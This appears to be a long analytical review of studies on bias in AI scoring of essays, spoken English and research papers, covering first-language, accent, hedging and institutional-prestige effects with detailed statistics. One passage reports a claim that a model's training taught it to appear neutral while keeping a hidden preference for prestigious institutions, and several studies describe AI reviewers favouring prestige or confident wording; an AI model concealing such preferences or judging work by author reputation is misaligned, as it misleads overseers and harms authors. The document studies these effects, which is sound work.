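Suppose that out of 500 papers, 40 (8%) pass only in the native version and 15 (3%) pass only in the non-native version, so 25 more papers pass when the style is native. A sign test on the 55 papers whose result flips gives a p-value of about 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the numbers were 28 and 27, there would be no sign of bias, but whether a paper passed would still depend on chance in 11% of cases, which is a different serious fault. Scoring the same version twice shows how many flips come from the software's randomness.

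The number of flips depends heavily on where the line is. If an LLM gives almost every paper 7 or 8 out of 10, a line at 4.5 will produce hardly any flips, even if the scores are biased. An organisation that accepts a fixed share of submissions should therefore count flips with the line at the score that would let that share through.

A matched comparison can also report, for each language group, the share of people who passed with human raters but failed with the software, and the share who failed with human raters but passed with the software. Noise in the human scores also affects these shares, so the checker should compare them with the same shares calculated between two human raters.

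## Test results for essay and spoken-English scoring

Researchers at ETS have compared the company's essay-scoring software, e-rater, with human raters many times. E-rater is a regression on counted features, such as grammar errors, average word length and the number of structural parts in an essay. The largest gap the researchers reported between e-rater and human scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, favoured non-native writers. GRE candidates wrote one "issue" essay, defending a view on a general question, and one "argument" essay, criticising someone else's reasoning.

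### E-rater and essays from mainland China

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found that e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores to most groups, but e-rater scored the mainland China group much higher. *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014) gives the sizes of these differences for issue essays written between July 2009 and February 2010. A plus sign means that e-rater scored the group higher than the human raters did.

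| Test centre | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |

The gap for mainland China is nearly seven times ETS's limit of 0.1 for a group, and no other country in the table exceeds that limit. Language transfer is an unlikely cause, because Taiwan shares a language with the mainland and its candidates would carry over much the same habits into English. On argument essays, e-rater gave essays from mainland China higher scores than human raters did and gave essays from Taiwan lower ones.

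Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that memorised passages caused the gap between e-rater and human scores for essays from mainland China. *A few more e-rater notes*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS's reasoning that coaching schools there had pupils learn large chunks of text to reproduce in the exam. A human rater who recognised such a passage might mark it down as somewhat off topic, while e-rater rewarded its clean grammar and good structure. The gap was smaller on the task that asked for a criticism of a particular argument, where a stock passage is harder to use, which supports this explanation. A second post, *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, quotes a later ETS report in which raters found "shell text", ready-made framing that suits almost any topic, to be common in essays from China.

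Ramineni, Williamson and Weng looked for other causes in the features that e-rater counts. On the issue task, candidates in mainland China made more errors of grammar, usage and mechanics than test-takers overall, but they also wrote longer essays, chose more sophisticated words and scored higher for organisation. The researchers then had five expert raters re-mark the essays on which e-rater and the human raters disagreed most. These were 90 issue essays by candidates from China, and 313 argument essays by candidates from China and Taiwan and African American candidates. The researchers concluded from this review that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content.

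The experts also seemed to reach their scores differently. In a longer report on the same problem, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) describe human raters as applying conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might give no more than 3 to any essay whose errors obscure its meaning, regardless of its length and vocabulary. In a weighted sum, the same essay could lose 0.5 for errors but gain 0.4 for length and 0.3 for vocabulary, a net gain of 0.2. A group that combines many errors with long essays and ambitious vocabulary will therefore score higher with the software than with people.

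The re-marked essays were those with the most extreme disagreements, so they explain the worst cases better than the average one. The experts also used the same scoring guide as the original raters. Still, the findings are consistent with each other, and none of them implies that the human raters were unfair to mainland candidates.

The gap did not affect anyone's result. On the GRE, ETS used e-rater only to check a human score, and added a second human rating if the two disagreed. Averaging the human and e-rater scores would have raised mainland China's mean score on the issue essay by about 0.22 of a point and left Taiwan's almost unchanged.

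### A fine-tuned LLM on essays from 11 first languages

LLMs do not depend on a designer's list of features, so they might avoid e-rater's tendency to reward length. Gayed ran the largest test of an LLM's scoring by writers' first language, using a Gemma 3 model that he had fine-tuned on 480 essays to score all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. The training essays answered two questions that are not among the eight in TOEFL11, so the model could not benefit from training on the same topics. The public ETS scores are bands, low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4.0 to 5.0), so Gayed sorted the model's half-point scores into the same three.

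The model gave 77.8% of essays the same band as the ETS raters and was off by two bands only twice. Kappa was 0.70, ETS's usual minimum, and varied only between 0.68 and 0.73 across the eight questions. Someone looking only at these results would have approved the model for use on new topics.

To compare languages, Gayed standardised the model's scores within each band and averaged them over the 1,100 essays from each first-language group. An offset of +0.55 means that the model scored that group's essays 0.55 standard deviations above the average for essays in the same band. The table lists each group's offset with the share of its essays that ETS raters had placed in the high band and the number of its essays in the training set.

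| First language | Offset | Essays in the high band | Training essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% | 23 |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% | 13 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% | 52 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% | 9 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% | 5 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% | 30 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% | 50 |
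| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% | 56 |

Speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) scored higher than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, by 0.33 points on the scoring scale for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones. The order of the 11 languages was nearly the same in every band (rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96), which random error would not produce.

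The offset hurts strong writers most. Among essays that ETS raters had put in the high band, the model did the same for 85.6% of those by German speakers but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. About 90 Japanese speakers would have lost a high mark given by human raters. At the bottom of the scale, the same tendency makes the model look more accurate for East Asian writers. It kept 66.0% of their low essays in the low band but only 48.3% of the European ones, moving the rest up. These opposite effects nearly cancel out in the overall agreement, which was 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers.

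Gayed first asked whether the mix of training essays was responsible. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of training essays and the offset was −0.43 (not statistically significant). Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number of training essays, but their offsets were −0.34 and +0.11. Chinese speakers wrote more than any other group and still scored below average. A shortage of examples therefore cannot be the cause, although 11 languages are too few to rule out a weaker influence.

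The offset shows only how the model differs from the ETS raters, so it does not include any unfairness they share.

### Two explanations for the offset

Gayed leaves two explanations open, and both may apply. Essays in the same band may differ in quality, because the bands are broader than the half-point scores they are compared with. Or the model may respond to features linked to a writer's first language, such as sentence structure, the organisation of the argument or typical errors, in a way that departs from the ETS scoring guide.

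In his figures, the offset closely follows the group's general level, a pattern that the regional comparison hides. The correlation between the offset and the share of essays in the high band is 0.94. Hindi speakers, who are not European, have one of the largest positive offsets, and Arabic speakers, who are not East Asian, have a clearly negative one. Broad bands would produce this pattern.

The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that the scores in each region follow a bell curve. The band shares then imply averages of about 3.6 for the European languages and 3.1 for the East Asian ones, and the same curves give the average true gap inside each band. The last column also allows for chance error in the human scores, assuming a reliability of 0.8.

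| Band | Gap Gayed found | Gap expected from broad bands alone | Gap expected from bands and noisy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On these assumptions, a perfectly fair scorer would show about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and three-quarters of it in the high band. A reliability of 0.7 would explain more of the gap, leaving 0.12 of a point or less unexplained in any band. The unexplained part has the same direction in every band, so it may well reflect a real difference between the scorer and the raters, but it is much smaller than the published gaps and its estimate depends on a guess about how the scores are distributed.

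The human bands are not always a sound reference either. The model scored two essays two bands higher than the human raters did. Both were by French speakers, and both break off mid-sentence, though they look like competent writing as they stand. Gayed thinks the raters may have seen a different text from the one in the collection, or an unfinished answer.

### An earlier test with GPT-3.5

Gayed compares his results with those of Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 880 TOEFL11 essays, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model was more lenient than the human raters towards all four groups, especially German speakers, with a standardised mean difference of +0.29. It rated all four of the German speakers' low essays as medium. Only the Spanish speakers' scores met ETS's thresholds for reliability.

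Two separately trained models from different companies thus favoured German speakers, and Gayed takes this as a sign that the cause lies in the writing rather than in one model. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies used the same collection and the same broad bands, so a fault in the bands would affect both. A model that is slightly lenient to everyone will also move more essays up a band in a group that has many just below a boundary, and German speakers probably had the most. Liu and colleagues had trained their model on 2,640 essays from the same collection, covering the same eight questions and four languages, so it had much more opportunity than the other model to learn patterns peculiar to that set.

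Liu and colleagues compared the model's scores with the raters' scores, while Gayed's offset compares each language group with the others in its band. A model can score Chinese speakers too high by the first measure and too low by the second if it inflates everyone else's scores even more. The comparison with the raters matters more for a test with a fixed pass mark, while the comparison between groups matters more when applicants compete for places.

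### GPT-4o on American school essays

Fine-tuning may cause such patterns, so studies that give an LLM only instructions are a useful contrast. In their study of 5,592 school essays, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions that included the scoring guide and three example essays, one weak, one middling and one excellent. Its agreement with the raters, measured by kappa, was 0.63 over all essays and between 0.46 and 0.61 on single topics, which is below ETS's minimum even before considering bias.

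Yang and colleagues split the essays by whether GPT-4o had correctly identified the writer as a native or non-native speaker in a separate session. For the essays it had identified correctly, first language explained 5.5% of the variance in scoring errors, and 9.3% after controlling for the human score. Errors were on average 0.21 of a point larger for non-native writers, on a scale of 1 to 6. For the essays where GPT-4o had been wrong or uncertain, neither share was significant, and errors were 0.04 of a point smaller for non-native writers.

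A regression on all the essays showed the same pattern. Correct recognition was associated with an error 0.16 lower for native speakers and 0.34 higher for non-native speakers. There are three difficulties with these apparently strong results.

Non-native writers wrote only 26 to 60 essays on each of five topics, but 374, two-thirds of their total, on the sixth, distance learning. A test could reliably detect a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations on distance learning, but only a gap of more than about half a standard deviation on the topic with 26 such essays. The overall result therefore depends heavily on the distance-learning topic. The extra error for recognised non-native writers was positive and significant on three topics, insignificant on two, and significantly negative on the topic of compulsory extracurricular activities.

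The regression also leaves the direction of the errors unclear. Some of its fitted average errors are negative, so the errors must be signed rather than absolute, but Yang and colleagues do not state whether a positive error means a score that is too high or too low. Their results show that GPT-4o was less reliable for the non-native writers it recognised, but not whether those pupils lost or gained marks.

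The researchers did not control which writers GPT-4o recognised as non-native, so the writers it recognised may simply have been harder to score. An experiment could have GPT-4o score randomly chosen essays with and without a note that the writers were non-native, then compare the scores.

ETS tested GPT-4o on school essays written between 2015 and 2019, using the human raters' scale and scoring guide. GPT-4o scored the essays almost a point lower than the human raters did, with a larger gap for Asian American pupils, according to The Hechinger Report. GPT-4o had no information about the pupils' race. Many Asian Americans are native English speakers, so this is not evidence about second-language writing, but it shows that an LLM without fine-tuning can differ from human raters more for one group than for another.

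### Results without a clear gap

Yancey and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate short essays by second-language writers on the CEFR, the European scale that runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most proficient). Yang and colleagues report that bias in these ratings did not vary significantly by gender or first language. This is evidence against the idea that every LLM penalises some first languages, though there could still be a gap too small for the sample to reveal. In the GRE table, e-rater's scores were also within 0.1 standard deviations of the raters' scores for four of the five countries.

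Large tests can reduce the uncertainty through balanced sampling. For the TCF, a French-language certificate, Wilkens and colleagues selected 27,683 of 450,000 essays, covering more than 164 languages, and balanced the sample by CEFR level and by the language candidates used most in daily life. Balancing by level weakens the link between a candidate's language and the part of the scale where a model makes its mistakes.

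Wilkens and colleagues show that a scoring model's mistakes can depend strongly on the level of the essay. They trained eight versions of a model based on CamemBERT, a French language model, and most reached a kappa of 0.89 against the official level, compared with 0.91 for single human raters. The best version tended to score essays at B2 or below too high and those at C1 and C2 too low, and it put about 56% of C2 essays in C1. If a certificate used such a model, a language community that sent mostly advanced candidates, perhaps because French is the language of its schools, would lose marks even if the model had learned nothing about its French.

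Their corpus also shows that single ratings can be unreliable. The two human raters differed by two levels on 791 essays. On these essays, kappa with the official level was 0.66 for the raters and about 0.82 for the models. The official level also drew on the candidate's other essays, so the models were closer than an individual rater to the candidate's overall ability. For essays like these, a gap between the software's score and one rater's score is weak evidence of bias.

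### Spoken English and accents

Spoken tests reveal a speaker's accent, which written tests do not. Older systems, such as the speech scorer that Loukina and colleagues examined, work from measured features of the speech. Noise in the human scores could explain most of the gaps between groups of speakers in that scorer's results, but not all of the gap for Japanese speakers. Newer models process the recording directly and can respond to an accent even when the words are identical.

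A University of Washington study of job interviews and tests had all speakers read the same script. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, a GeekWire news report from November, writes that Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British ones. Because the words were identical, differences in vocabulary, grammar and ideas cannot explain the gap. Biased human scores cannot explain it either, since the comparison does not depend on human scores.

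The meaning of the gap depends on the purpose of the score. A test of spoken English may fairly count pronunciation if listeners struggle to understand it, but an accent that is merely unfamiliar should not lower the score. In interviews for most jobs, identical answers should get identical marks for content. Reading from a script also shows less than conversation, which reveals a candidate's fluency and grammar as well as accent. These could outweigh the accent or add to its effect.

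*VIBE* (2026) tests audio models on open-ended requests spoken in different accents and measures how far the answers differ between groups of speakers, with zero meaning no difference. It uses two sets of recordings. In the original set, every speaker reads the same paragraph, and in the check set, 24 speakers with other first languages read a wider range of sentences. In both sets, accent made the most difference when the model gave advice and the least when it reviewed a job candidate. The check-set averages were 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviewing a candidate. The models most sensitive to accent in one set were generally the most sensitive in the other (rank correlation 0.76), so the effect comes from the models and not from a few unusual voices.

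The measure shows that answers differ, but not who benefits. A low figure for reviewing candidates is therefore compatible with the Washington result, because a small but consistent difference can still determine who gets an interview.

### Why the results conflict

The results disagree most clearly about Chinese speakers. E-rater scored essays from mainland China well above the scores human raters gave, Gayed's Gemma model scored Chinese speakers below others in the same band, and Liu and colleagues' GPT-3.5 scored them leniently, though less so than German speakers. The difference is partly due to the software. A formula that rewards length and sophisticated words will favour candidates who have prepared long, polished passages, while an LLM can respond to whether a passage suits the question, and perhaps also to phrasing that the scoring guide doesn't mention. The tests also differed.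 The GRE essays came from 2009 and 2010 and were grouped by test centre, while the TOEFL essays came from 2006 and 2007 and were grouped by first language, so "Chinese" refers to different groups of people.

Findings can also conflict because some models pull scores towards the middle of the scale. Gayed's model and the French models raised the scores of weak essays and lowered those of strong ones. Under such a model, a group with many strong writers can lose marks relative to human raters and still score higher than weaker groups within a band, so two careful researchers could report opposite findings about the same scores.

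Some studies probably found no clear gap because their samples were too small. The differences that remain after allowing for broad bands and noisy ratings are around 0.1 of a point, and detecting them takes hundreds of essays from each language. Yang and colleagues had that many non-native essays on only one topic, and those writers presumably had several different first languages.

ETS could resolve much of this with one experiment. It holds the original half-point scores for the TOEFL essays, so its researchers could score the same essays with e-rater, a fine-tuned LLM and an LLM given only instructions, compare the results for each language, and collect several new ratings for a sample. Until someone does that, a school or test provider cannot rely on results from another system, and it should repeat the check on its own candidates each time it changes the model or the questions.

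## Test results for AI review of research papers

Rewrite tests compare scores for the same work in different styles, so they avoid the human scores that cause much of the uncertainty about essay scoring. In *Style over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran such a test on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers drawn at random from each of 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper in four ways, in English typical of native speakers, in English typical of non-native speakers, in confident wording and in cautious wording. Six other LLMs then reviewed the versions one at a time, without seeing authors' names, figures or appendices.

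### Native and non-native style

The table shows the percentage of papers on which each version got the higher overall rating. The remaining papers were ties.

| Reviewing model | Native higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Cautious higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
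| Qwen3 VL | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

The native version won between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. Average ratings were the same to one decimal place for five models and differed by 0.1 points for GLM 4.7. Results were similar for accepted and rejected papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result did not change with any of three shorter versions of the reviewing instructions.

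The result is good evidence against a strong preference, but the test could have missed a weak one. GPT-5.5 rated the two versions differently on about 156 papers. That is enough to reliably detect a split of about 61 to 39, but the actual split was about 56 to 44.

GPT-5.5 may also be an exception on acceptance decisions. With the acceptance threshold at 4.5, it accepted only the native version of 31 papers (6.2%) and only the non-native version of 15 (3.0%). Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe these flips as largely balanced, which is true of the other models, but a sign test on GPT-5.5's flips gives a p-value of about 0.03. With six models tested, one such result could easily be chance.

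Four of the six models gave the native versions higher marks for clarity 1.3 to 2.1 times as often as the reverse. Marks for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed. A conference that uses the overall rating would therefore see little effect, but one that adds up the marks for each criterion could let this preference affect its decisions. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the non-native versions were harder to follow, which the study did not test with human readers.

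The native versions also contained more hedges (cautious words such as "may", "suggests" or "likely"), with 2.3 per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the non-native versions. Hedges tend to lower the ratings, so this slight handicap could have hidden part of a preference for native style.

An additional experiment on 126 papers reduced this problem by combining the two kinds of rewriting, so that the native and non-native versions were both confident or both cautious. The native version did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and the same in one. Only one difference was significant: when both versions were confident, GPT-5.5 rated the native one higher on 17 papers and the non-native one higher on 5 (p = 0.017). One significant result in twelve is weak evidence, but it came from GPT-5.5, the model that also made the uneven decisions.

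When told to give weight to linguistic style, Gemma 3 favoured the native versions by 2.9 to 1, much as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the same check. Qwen3 VL's ratio of 1.7 was not significant, and GLM 4.7 remained exactly even. Either these two models did not follow the instruction or the style differences were too small to affect their ratings, so their even results in the main test are weaker evidence of fairness than those of the other four.

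### What the rewrites leave out

The non-native versions contained no grammatical errors, and about two-thirds of their sentences were identical to the original. The results therefore apply to careful, correct English written by an experienced researcher, and do not show how the models would rate a paper with errors such as missing articles or "despite of".

No real second-language writers took part. Claude Opus 5 rewrote the papers in one general non-native style, so the test cannot show whether a model treats Korean and Spanish writers differently. Claude rewrote each section separately, which left the order of the argument unchanged. The topics also stayed the same, so the test would not detect the bias against papers about languages other than English that Barkhordar and colleagues found among human reviewers.

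### Confident and cautious wording

Changing how confident the wording sounded had a much larger effect. All six models favoured the confident version, which won between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often as the cautious one, and every difference was significant. For 21.0% of papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8% it accepted only the cautious one. For GLM 4.7, the figures were 19.6% and 7.9%. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed their decisions because their average ratings were around 7 and 8, far above the acceptance threshold.

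The effect extended beyond clarity. All six models gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments and results were the same. When a confident non-native version was compared with a cautious native one, all six models favoured the non-native version, four of them significantly.

The size of the effect depends on how cautious the rewrites were. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times the 1.5 in the original texts. The confident versions had 0.8, much closer to the originals. The 21% is therefore mainly the effect of very heavy hedging, and most authors would gain much less by sounding more certain. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions slightly above the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 of a point, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated them lower.

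Gemini 3.5 Flash rated all four kinds of rewrite at least about half a point below the originals, so something other than confidence must also have affected its ratings. As instructed, the rewrites left out every reference to an appendix, which may have made the papers look less thorough.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues then tried to separate hedges from boosters, which are words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". They used a word list and simple rules to edit the rewrites, and tested three models:

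- Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings of all three.
- Removing boosters from the confident versions lowered only Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings.
- Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered the ratings of all three.

Together these results suggest that the models penalise hedging more than they reward strong claims. But adding either kind of word lowered the ratings, and some of the drop may come from awkward sentences, which automatic rules for inserting words can produce. This doubt does not apply to the main comparison, where an LLM rewrote the sentences.

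A stronger objection is that cautious wording can change what a paper claims. In one example, the original describes changing a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content", and the cautious version changes this to "while seeking to preserve". A method that seeks to preserve the content may have failed, so a reviewer could reasonably want more evidence. The researchers told Claude Opus 5 to leave the strength of the claims unchanged, but a reviewer sees only the resulting text. On their automatic check of factual agreement with the original, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Some of the penalty may therefore be a fair response to weaker claims. Lower marks for evidence are harder to justify when the experiments and numbers are identical.

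### Could a penalty for hedging fall on some language groups?

Hyland and Milton (1997), in *Qualification and certainty in L1 and L2 students' writing*, found that native and second-language writers differ in the range and precision of the words they use to express certainty. Conventions for expressing certainty may also differ between academic traditions, such as the English and Bulgarian ones that Vassileva examined in 2001. A model that responds to hedging could therefore treat two language groups differently even if it has no preference for native style.

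Which groups would lose marks depends on how they hedge in English. Writers who know few hedging phrases may state their findings without them and so gain from the models' preference. In the rewrites, the non-native versions had fewer hedges than the native ones. Writers from a tradition that values caution may hedge more than the reviewers' instructions allow for and lose marks. Writers could also put the right number of hedges in the wrong places, which counts of hedging words would not show.

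Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the cautious versions 0.41 of a point below the confident ones, which had about 13 fewer hedges per 1,000 words. If the loss is proportional to the number of hedges, a group that uses two more hedges per 1,000 words than others would lose roughly 0.06 of a point. For GLM 4.7, the model with the largest gap in average ratings, the loss would be roughly 0.12. These small losses could still matter to papers close to the acceptance line. A conference could check the risk in its own submissions by counting hedges by authors' first language, or by country if it has not recorded language.

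### Long sentences and difficult words

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) looked for links between writing style and AI scores in 99,277 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini) scored each article from its title and abstract alone, using the instructions written for the human assessors, and the researchers averaged the scores.

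ChatGPT's scores were more closely linked to complex writing than human scores were. In clinical medicine, the correlation between average sentence length and score was 0.31 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for human judgement. ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with reading difficulty in 23 of the 34 subjects, compared with 9 for human scores, and with word length in 28, compared with 11. In modern languages, longer sentences went with lower human scores. Abstract length was not consistently linked to ChatGPT's scores, which were higher for longer abstracts in 22 subjects and lower in 7.

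The human scores are a weak point. The assessment destroyed its scores for individual articles, so most of the comparison uses the average score of the department that submitted each article. For 3,000 articles in health and life sciences, the scores are Thelwall's own estimates. An average of many ChatGPT scores is steadier than one person's judgement, and a steadier score will correlate more strongly with any feature of the text. But chance error in the human scores would halve a correlation only if they were about a quarter as reliable as ChatGPT's, so it probably does not explain the whole gap in clinical medicine.

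Kousha and Thelwall stress that they did not test cause and effect. Technical topics need longer words, so ChatGPT may have been rewarding the topic rather than the wording. The rewriting study changed the writing directly and found no clear effect on overall ratings, but its native and non-native versions differed only slightly in reading difficulty (17.4 against 16.8 on the Gunning Fog index, which combines sentence length and the share of complex words). A larger difference might still lead to lower ratings for easier writing, in which case second-language writers who use short sentences and common words would lose marks.

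The articles all came from British universities, so the study cannot compare countries. Kousha and Thelwall report that an earlier analysis, *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Kurt, 2025), found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to research from some countries. They point out that this could reflect real differences in quality, because some countries invest more in research.

### When the reviewer sees who wrote the paper

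Some journals use single-blind review, in which reviewers know the authors' names. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested nine older LLMs, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, under these conditions. They took 252 papers from ICLR 2025 and attached an invented author from one of eight highly ranked institutions or one of eight lower-ranked ones. All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions. In comparisons on accepted papers, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the paper higher with the highly ranked institution 25.2% of the time and with the lower-ranked one 7.4% of the time.

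The researchers gave each author a name typical of the institution's country, so the overall gap combines the effects of prestige and nationality. Comparing institutions within one country separates the two, because the names are the same. The table shows these comparisons for GPT-4o mini. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons with institutions from the other group in which the model rated the paper higher with the listed affiliation.

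| Country | Highly ranked | Lower-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| United States | MIT 18.8, Carnegie Mellon 14.9 | Texas A&M–Kingsville 6.8, Savannah State 5.8 |
| Germany | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems 16.8, TU Munich 16.5 | Rostock 9.5 |
| China | Peking 14.4, Tsinghua 12.9 | Henan 6.3 |

The gap is large within every country, so country cannot explain most of it, though it also seems to matter. Among the eight lower-ranked institutions, the German one came first or second for seven of the nine models, and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia came last for GPT-4o mini. However, the study includes only one or two institutions per country, so it cannot separate a country's effect from that of a particular university's reputation.

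Some reviews gave the affiliation as a reason. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and QwQ-32B called authors from Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". These remarks concern the university rather than the author's English, so a paper from Lagos could lose marks for coming from a Nigerian university as well as for its writing.

Career details also had a clear effect. GPT-4o mini rated the same paper higher in 35 to 52% of cases when its author had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none, and lower in at most 2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated a senior researcher's paper above an undergraduate's in 40 to 48% of cases, and below it in 2 to 6%. A publication record can also carry historical bias. If earlier reviewers rejected a researcher's papers because of her English, she has a shorter record, and a model that rewards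 long records will disadvantage her again even if her new paper is in perfect English.

### Preferences too small to change the stated score

For the seven open models, the researchers also looked behind the stated rating. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible rating before it produces one, and the probabilities give an average:

expected rating = sum of (each rating × its probability)

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a 7 when the author is at MIT, but 65% to a 6 and 35% to a 7 when the author is at Gondar. The stated rating is 6 both times, but the expected rating falls from 6.40 to 6.35.

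Ministral 8B's stated ratings of accepted papers favoured the highly ranked institution in 4.3% of comparisons, the lower-ranked one in 1.5%, and neither in 94.2%. But its expected ratings favoured the highly ranked institution in 68.6% and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias and suggest that later training taught the model to appear neutral without removing the preference.

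Rounding is a simpler explanation. Excluding ties, the highly ranked institution won 74% of comparisons by stated rating and 72% by expected rating. The preference is about equally one-sided, but most of the differences are too small to change a whole-number score. The percentages do not show the typical margin of a win.

Small rating differences still matter when an organisation ranks papers by expected ratings or averages many reviews of each paper, because both methods preserve differences that rounding hides. They can also determine the rating when two whole numbers are about equally likely. To measure how often author details change decisions, the researchers set an acceptance line based on ICLR's 31.7% acceptance rate and compared decisions with and without those details. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding a lower-ranked affiliation turned 17.5% of acceptances into rejections, compared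 with 10.3% for a highly ranked one. Across the four models in this analysis, the kind of institution changed the share of flipped decisions by 2 to 7 percentage points.

### Prestige audits with smaller effects

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini as an editor and reviewer of ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. The researchers combined 40 invented names with two elite and two less prestigious universities and repeated each request 50 times, producing about 400,000 outputs. As a reviewer, GPT-4o mini recommended rejection in 6.7% of reviews without author details and 5.0% of reviews with them. A less prestigious affiliation raised the rejection rate by half a percentage point. The effects of gender and race were close to zero.

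The large number of outputs makes the estimates for these ten papers precise, but other papers might give different results. The penalty on rejections appeared mainly in the biological sciences, and only three of the papers were in that area. All ten had already passed review at a strong journal, so few were likely to be borderline between acceptance and rejection.

Even with names removed, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, although the papers were very recent. Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts until it could no longer do so. An AI reviewer might therefore respond to an author's reputation in a review that the organisers believe is blind.

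In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found no effect of prestige. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed 165 papers from ICLR 2026 with no author details, a prestigious affiliation or a modest one. Qwen's average ratings were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral's were just as close together.

These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. When the models had only the text, they gave every group of papers an average of 7.0 to 7.2, from those that human reviewers clearly rejected (average human score 3.4) to those they clearly accepted (6.8). If the ratings barely change with a paper's quality, they are unlikely to change with its author. The modest institutions were also invented, so the models could not associate them with a reputation, as they might with a real university.

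### Comparison with human reviewers

In Lepp and Smith's data, human reviewers at ICLR before ChatGPT rated papers with authors in Asia at most 0.18 of a point lower. AI reviewers' scores for native and non-native style mostly differed by less than 0.1, but the two gaps are not directly comparable because the human gap includes real errors and any real differences in research quality, which the AI gap excludes. A fairer comparison would give AI reviewers the abstracts in non-standard English that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues gave to human raters.

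There is little evidence on how human reviewers respond to confidence. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a simulated review study from 2024 that found a modest link between writing style and recommendations to publish. In their own study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings were closer to those of the human reviewers than any other model's. It agreed with the other reviewers of a paper more closely than a single human reviewer did, but it also had the strongest preference for confident wording.

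Human decisions provide a closer comparison on prestige. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance line, where an area chair makes the final decision. At equal reviewer scores, chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. A stricter test could not rule out chance for either figure, but the gap in 2026 was 2.8 points and passed that test.

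Many authors post their papers online before ICLR's decision, which can reveal their names to the chairs. The gap was 3.4 points for papers that chairs could have identified this way and 0.2 points for the rest. It was 2 to 7 points for LLMs that saw the affiliation directly, so the older AI reviewers were roughly as sensitive to prestige as human chairs, or somewhat more so.

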